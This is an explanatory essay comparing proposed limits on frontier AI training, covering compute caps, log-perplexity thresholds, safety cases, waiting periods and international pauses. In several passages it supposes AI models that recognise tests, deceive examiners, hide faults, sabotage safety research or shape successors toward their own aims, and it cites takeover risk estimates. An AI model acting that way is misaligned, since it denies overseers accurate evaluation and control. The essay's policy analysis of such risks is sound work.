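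Most of the stops also ended because the developer had repaired something around the model, such as a gap in a sandbox or a weak filter. A company can find and fix a problem like that in a few weeks. Showing that a capable model would not misuse its abilities is a different kind of task. In August, OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead with its largest reinforcement learning run, but when it announced the restart it cited only its new safety and security requirements. When the fault lay in the model itself, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI abandoned that version and went back to the base model.

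## Where proposed limits would fall, and how long they would last

A company that stops its own training also decides when to start again. Several people and groups have proposed limits that would bind every developer, with conditions for going further that everyone would know in advance. Hardly any of these proposals give a number for the limit.

MIRI is the main exception. Its November 2025 draft treaty would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in a post for OpenAI that developers should agree on a first shared limit, based largely on how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman's principles, and the fifth of Amodei's proposed principles for legislation, would make progress past certain thresholds depend on safeguards. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, sets out several ways the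 American government could slow its companies down. The bill from Sanders and Casar belongs with these proposals.

| Proposal | Where the line falls | What would raise it | Effect on today's frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ training operations, about 1/500 of the estimate for Grok 4 | Confidence that stronger AI would not bring catastrophe | Halt, with new models limited to far less computing than existing ones |
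| Sanders and Casar's bill | Development of advanced AI stops; superintelligence banned | Comprehensive federal rules end the pause; nothing lifts the ban | Pause, then a permanent ceiling further up |
| AI Futures' first option | The strongest models companies have when the rule begins | Rules under which training can resume | Pause |
| Pachocki's first limit | A level of log-perplexity not yet named | A concrete advance in understanding and monitoring models | No effect until a model reaches the limit, then a pause |
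| Altman and Brockman's principles | Successive thresholds not yet named | Sufficient safeguards, judged first on monitorability | The same |
| Amodei's fifth principle | Thresholds that an agency would choose | Corresponding improvements in safety and security | Slowdown or pause, depending on the thresholds |
| AI Futures' nine-month lag | AI research may use only models at least nine months old | Models become usable as they age | Slowdown, with newer models withdrawn from AI research |

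None of these proposals is meant to take existing models away from customers, though an agency could use Amodei's principle to do so by setting a threshold below the level of models already on sale.

### A limit on computing

Developers know roughly how many arithmetic operations a training run will take, so an inspector could enforce the limit in MIRI's proposed treaty without judging what the finished model can do. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025. The treaty's limit of 10²⁴ is some 500 times lower. The treaty is meant to let people keep using current, safe applications, so it would be a halt rather than a rollback. But a company replacing a model already on sale would have to train the new one with a tiny fraction of the computing.

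The wide margin suits an institute whose researchers doubt that tests can put an upper bound on a model's abilities. A limit just below the frontier would be of little use to them, because they would not trust anyone to determine whether a model exceeded it.

The limit would loosen over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability fell threefold every year, a 500-fold gap would close in under six years. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and inspectors would find research much harder to monitor than chips.

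### A limit on how well models predict text

Pachocki would measure the model itself, using log-perplexity. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Log-perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so a lower figure means a better model. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a log-perplexity of L means the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of e⁻ᴸ.

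| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The differences look small, but GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation and GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year before they began, at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results. He stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which ability would appear at which value. This unpredictability is the best argument for his limit, because a limit on log-perplexity can stop a developer before it finds out what the next model can do.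 A threshold for a dangerous skill works only if somebody has thought of the skill and built a test for it.

The range he worries about is close, at 0.06 to 0.08 below the mathematics model, which is at most the distance between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out in late 2025, so most of the improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 took about a year. At that speed OpenAI would reach the range by mid-2027. Pachocki thinks progress could be faster still, because AI may soon contribute to pretraining research as suddenly as it did to mathematics.

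Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should go. At 0.76 it would be an immediate halt for OpenAI. At 0.70 it would allow one more large step and then require a pause until researchers reached a stated milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He expects current ways of auditing models to work less well in the new range, and models to notice more often that they are being tested or trained. He also doubts that work on alignment and monitoring will move fast enough for pretraining to go at full speed, so he seems to expect the limit to constrain development.

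He admits four flaws in the metric. Developers use different test data, which makes their figures hard to compare. A better figure doesn't correspond to any particular task. The metric misses progress outside pretraining, most importantly step-by-step reasoning, which greatly improves a model without changing its log-perplexity. No one knows the lowest possible value, since some text is unpredictable however good the model. As models approach that value, smaller improvements in the metric will bring larger gains in ability, so limits set at equal intervals would allow bigger and bigger jumps.

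The third flaw is the most damaging for a cap. Suppose that in 2023 developers had agreed not to go below GPT-4's log-perplexity. Going by the graph, that limit would have blocked GPT-4.5, a larger model, but allowed the more capable GPT-5.2 almost three years later, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from the later stages of training. A company held at a limit today could likewise put its effort into those stages. Pachocki does propose combining perplexity with other measurements, and a workable cap would depend heavily on what those were.

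Companies have started comparing their models on a small scale. Microsoft reports that its MAI-2 Base scores 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. It could compare them because OpenAI lent it the test data and both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. OpenAI's main test data comes from its own code, so other companies would probably want a different test, and Microsoft suggests a unit that doesn't depend on tokens. Anthropic has published no figures. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic prefers tests of capability but has named no concrete alternative, and that securities law may prevent it from saying much until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market flotation ends.

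### Thresholds without numbers

Altman and Brockman also favour perplexity, alongside other tests, and want monitorability to determine who may pass the first threshold. But the first of the two principles that OpenAI published for them would limit how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become, even if developers align it perfectly, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. A company could therefore show that a model had no bad aims and still not be allowed to build it. The limits would rise with confidence in safety methods and "as human capabilities grow", which could take a very long time.

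Amodei would have a qualified government agency set the thresholds. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) reports that he gives no values for them, that he prefers blocking models to capping computing, and that the law would apply only to the companies at the frontier. The agency could block a model that passed a threshold without "corresponding improvements in safety and security".

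That phrase allows a looser reading than OpenAI's demand for sufficient safeguards. If a new model's filters let through half as many dangerous requests, an agency might well call the improvement "corresponding", even if the model's greater abilities had raised the expected harm. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each model's risk with a fixed level, which again requires deciding how much risk to tolerate.

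The burden of proof is also uncertain. Amodei's second principle would let the government block models that present an "unacceptable risk to the public". In October TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* described a confidential Anthropic draft, obtained by Politico, that set the threshold at more than a billion dollars of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Those harms are much smaller than the ones in OpenAI's 2025 framework, so the rule could block more models. But if the government must first show that a model threatens such harm, the rule would allow many models that a cap at the assurable level would block.

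### Safety cases as the gate

The second OpenAI principle and Amodei's fifth both require someone to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Westover thinks nobody can do that yet for a model capable enough to be dangerous. If he is right, honest auditors would reject every case for such a model, and development would stop. He doesn't put it that bluntly, but he lists among his smaller worries that the rule might pause development for too long, which would delay AI's benefits and might let an adversary build powerful AI first. He mainly expects that auditors would instead yield to pressure and approve too much.

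His other objections concern incentives. Because nobody can write down what a good safety case looks like, a regulator could be lenient with a favoured company without anyone being able to prove it. A rule that punishes bad conduct gives companies a reason to avoid tests in which a model might misbehave, or not to release the model, so the public would know less about what the strongest models can do. A promise to stop at some future danger is also hard for a rival to believe, whereas a company that stops now shows it is serious by losing money.

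Westover's own group, the AI Futures Project, had been more favorable to safety cases three months earlier. In August it called a maximum level of risk, enforced by independent assessors, its best guess at the ideal system, provided there was time to prepare. A limit of that kind rewards a company for choosing a slower but safer design, or for withdrawing a model caught misbehaving. A fixed limit on computing for research rewards neither choice, and most of the extra time it provides comes while models are still weak, when that time is least useful. Westover doesn't retract the group's view in his post, since he claims only that safety cases are the wrong gate at present.

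A worked example in the August proposal shows how much risk even a well-run gate might let through. The group supposes that a full-speed race to superhuman AI would carry a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that a good system of risk limits could reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, the limit comes to roughly 1 per cent per company per month. Three companies running that risk independently would reach a combined 40 per cent in about 17 months. At that rate, a company held to the strictest lifetime limit, 0.25 per cent, would use it up in about a week. The group says it is highly uncertain about these illustrative figures. But the example sets the limit at the level of risk one country can achieve while its rival keeps racing, which may be far above what anyone would call safe.

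Amodei answers in his November essay that AI can be built safely. He argues that the size of the risk depends on choices, such as how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can look inside, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he writes, the risks can become very small. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei neither explains this claim nor says how Anthropic would find out if it were false. The complaint seems fair, because a company's willingness to hold a model back helps only if something does look wrong, and the experiments with hidden faults suggest that a fault can easily escape notice.

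Even so, Amodei's claim that safe AI is possible and Westover's claim that nobody could show a dangerous model to be safe could both be true, because a model could be safe without anyone being able to show it. But Amodei's fifth principle relies on people being able to show that safety has kept up, which Westover denies. If Westover is right, an agency that applied the principle strictly would impose the pause that Amodei calls infeasible and undesirable.

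Westover's claim is too strong in one respect. People know, at least in outline, how to argue that a dangerous model is safe against some kinds of misuse. A developer can hire attackers, measure how often they get past the filters, and restrict the most dangerous abilities to vetted customers. OpenAI made roughly that case for Astra. Its evidence was mixed, but a regulator could say what better evidence would look like. The claim holds up much better for a model that might deceive its examiners, because a good test result could be part of the deception.

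AI Futures would limit the computing American companies use to make models stronger, or bar them from using recent models in AI research, while they improve their security and researchers develop a science of risk assessment. Meanwhile, the American government would seek an international ban on building powerful AI until that science exists. If it failed to secure the ban, it would sabotage Chinese development to gain more time for safety work.

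### How fast the assurable level could rise

Lifland thinks getting the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". He does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has estimated a less than 20 per cent chance that companies will manage high-assurance safety cases for very powerful AI if it arrives soon. Karnofsky said in 2024 that mature risk assessment could take decades.

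These are all informed guesses about AI far more powerful than today's. It might take much less time to show that a model one step beyond Astra is safe enough than to show the same for a superintelligence. Karnofsky also made his remark before AI agents could do much research.

Some results from 2026 are more encouraging. In an August study, AI researchers mitigated all ten of the alignment failures they targeted. This is progress on known faults, but it raises the assurable level less than it might seem to. A developer also has to show that a model has no other serious faults, and a method for repairing known ones doesn't show that.

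METR estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress has about doubled, which might also be grounds for optimism if safety research has sped up as much. But the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and much safety research is not of that kind. Nobody has published a comparable figure for safety research.

Doubling the speed of research would help only if the frontier stood still or moved slowly. Suppose, treating capability as a single scale, that today's best models are three steps above the level that can be assured, and that each year safety methods gain one step and models gain two. Without a cap, the gap is four steps after one year and five after two. If AI doubles both speeds, the gap grows twice as fast. Under a halt, safety methods would close the gap in three years at the old speed and in a year and a half at the doubled one. The numbers are invented, but whenever capabilities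 improve faster than safety methods, doubling both speeds makes the gap grow faster without a halt and shortens the halt needed to close it.

### Does safety research need stronger models?

The halt in that example depends on the assumption that safety researchers would work as fast under a cap as without one. Many people doubt this. *The Checklist*, an essay on what success at AI safety would involve, predicts that if the most powerful models ever have adequate safeguards, this will probably be because earlier models greatly helped safety research. If development stops before those earlier models exist, that help may not come. A commenter on *The Checklist* would therefore concentrate on gaining time later, by building trustworthy AI systems that can replace human researchers and then having more than three years before anyone needs to build something much stronger.

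AI Futures agrees that a year with highly capable AI is worth more than a year with weak AI, since the systems can help with alignment and governance. But it also sees an advantage in stopping earlier, because governments and companies would learn how to do it, and a country that plans to wait for the right moment may miss it while people are still arguing about whether it has come. The group is confident that strict limits make sense once companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than their AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether strict limits would do any good today.

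A halt at today's frontier would leave researchers with models that METR guesses already account for most of Anthropic's speed-up. Many useful experiments also need far less capable models. For example, the agent that audited 56 planted models ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models. A rollback to the models of spring 2025, however, would take away most of the help that AI now gives to research. The need for strong assistants is therefore a good argument against very low caps but a weak one against a cap at today's level.

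Researchers also need stronger models to study, because they can't learn how a future model hides a fault from one that can't hide it. A cap could exempt models built only for safety research. But given the July attack on Hugging Face, an exemption for training stronger models would bring back much of the danger. It is safer to exempt the use of existing models, as Amodei does. He proposes a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors, but it doesn't apply to safety work.

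Using a possibly untrustworthy model for safety research carries its own risk, because the model might sabotage the work or shape its successor to share its aims. AI Futures says one benefit of the nine-month lag is that it delays the point when models could do this. AISI found no unprompted sabotage of safety research when it tested Astra, which is reassuring about current models. A stronger model would need the same test, and might be more likely to recognise that it was being tested.

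Under any cap, somebody has to make sure that companies use the time it gives them to work on safety. AI Futures thinks a regulator would find it very hard to tell safety research from research that makes models stronger, because most projects do some of both. It would therefore require companies to set aside a share of their computing for research whose code and results they must publish. A company could still use that share to improve its models, but it would pay the full cost while its competitors shared the benefit. The share would start at about 5 per cent and move towards 25 per cent once the rule seemed to be producing more safety than capability.

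### How much time a slowdown buys

Rules that let companies continue at a lower speed would give safety researchers much less time. Lifland's estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, in which AI increasingly speeds up the research that produces its successors. In this model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining gains only a few days because the company's research continues in the meantime. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days delays AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months.

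The waiting period does better because it slows AI's self-improvement. Each generation has to wait before it can help build the next, so the delays add up. In the model, each extra day of waiting delays the first of these milestones by up to a day and the second by one and a half to two days.

Two assumptions favour the proposal. The model assumes that the rule starts in January 2027, although no such law exists, and that the wait applies to every small improvement in an AI model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could introduce a series of modest improvements without triggering the wait. The estimates are also medians of wide distributions, and they assume that AI speeds up research considerably. If Naam is right that tests overstate what AI does for real research, the waiting period would achieve less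 but also matter less, because there would be less acceleration to hold back. AI Futures points out that people who doubt rapid self-improvement therefore have little reason to oppose such a rule.

Other proposed slowdowns would limit the resources that go into research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give an example in which a company cuts the share of its computing used for improving capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent, with 51 per cent serving customers. Companies would log what every chip was doing, and outsiders would check the logs. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that companies determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. IFP, a policy institute, proposes that the government decide which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company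 crossed one, it would have incentives to move its chips and staff to new uses of existing AI or to making automated research safer.

International competition limits how long any of these rules could last in one country. AI Futures estimated in August that American models were four to eight months ahead of China's, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American work. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym, puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. So a halt in the United States alone could probably last about a year before the country had to give up either its lead or the halt. If the assurable level takes many years to reach the frontier, a halt in one country would end well before then.

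But the lead may be a poor reason to hurry. According to AI Futures, American companies' security is not good enough to keep out a hostile state, and a country that races ahead may have its best models stolen. A company that slowed down and improved its security might end up with a larger lead when it mattered most. An agreement between the United States and China would avoid the choice. AI Futures thinks an agreement could provide years, perhaps decades, of extra time, but would take longer to negotiate and need better ways to check that both sides complied.

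### Could a pause become permanent?

An agreement that lasts for decades raises the opposite worry. If the condition for lifting a limit is evidence that nobody knows how to produce, a pause may never end, whatever the law calls it. The agency in charge would have reasons to be slow, because the public would blame it for a disaster that followed an approval but would rarely hear of a medicine that a refusal delayed by years. Such delays do real harm. Amodei wrote in September that his father died of a disease that was curable just a few years later.

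Some proposed limits are meant to be permanent. Common Dreams quotes Casar as saying that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and the ban in his bill with Sanders has no end date. A cap at the assurable level is supposed to rise when the evidence improves, and its supporters have to explain why anybody should believe that it will. It would help to write down beforehand the condition for raising the limit, as Pachocki wants developers to do, and to guarantee safety research a share of computing so that the evidence has a chance to improve.

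Grace doubts that a society would leave such a useful technology alone for long, and rivalry between states makes that doubt more plausible. A long limit that suddenly collapsed could be worse than one that never ended. During a treaty, countries might keep accumulating chips without using them to develop stronger AI. If the treaty then broke down, they could use all of those chips for training at once, and AI might advance faster than it would have without the treaty. AI Futures takes this risk seriously enough to have proposed that each side should be able to destroy the other's computing if the agreement failed.

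Carlsmith also has doubts about an indefinite shutdown, but argues for building the ability to stop. Having that ability commits nobody to using it, or to using it for long, but without it nobody could choose to stop. People who disagree about whether AI development should stop today can therefore agree on much of the preparation. AI Futures suggests choosing auditors and settling their access in advance, trying out a minimum share of computing for safety research, and developing equipment that can verify what chips are doing in another country. If two governments had to stop AI development without this preparation, the group expects that each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time. With inspectors and equipment in place, they could stop only the work that worried them, leave existing services running, and raise the limit in stages as the evidence allowed.
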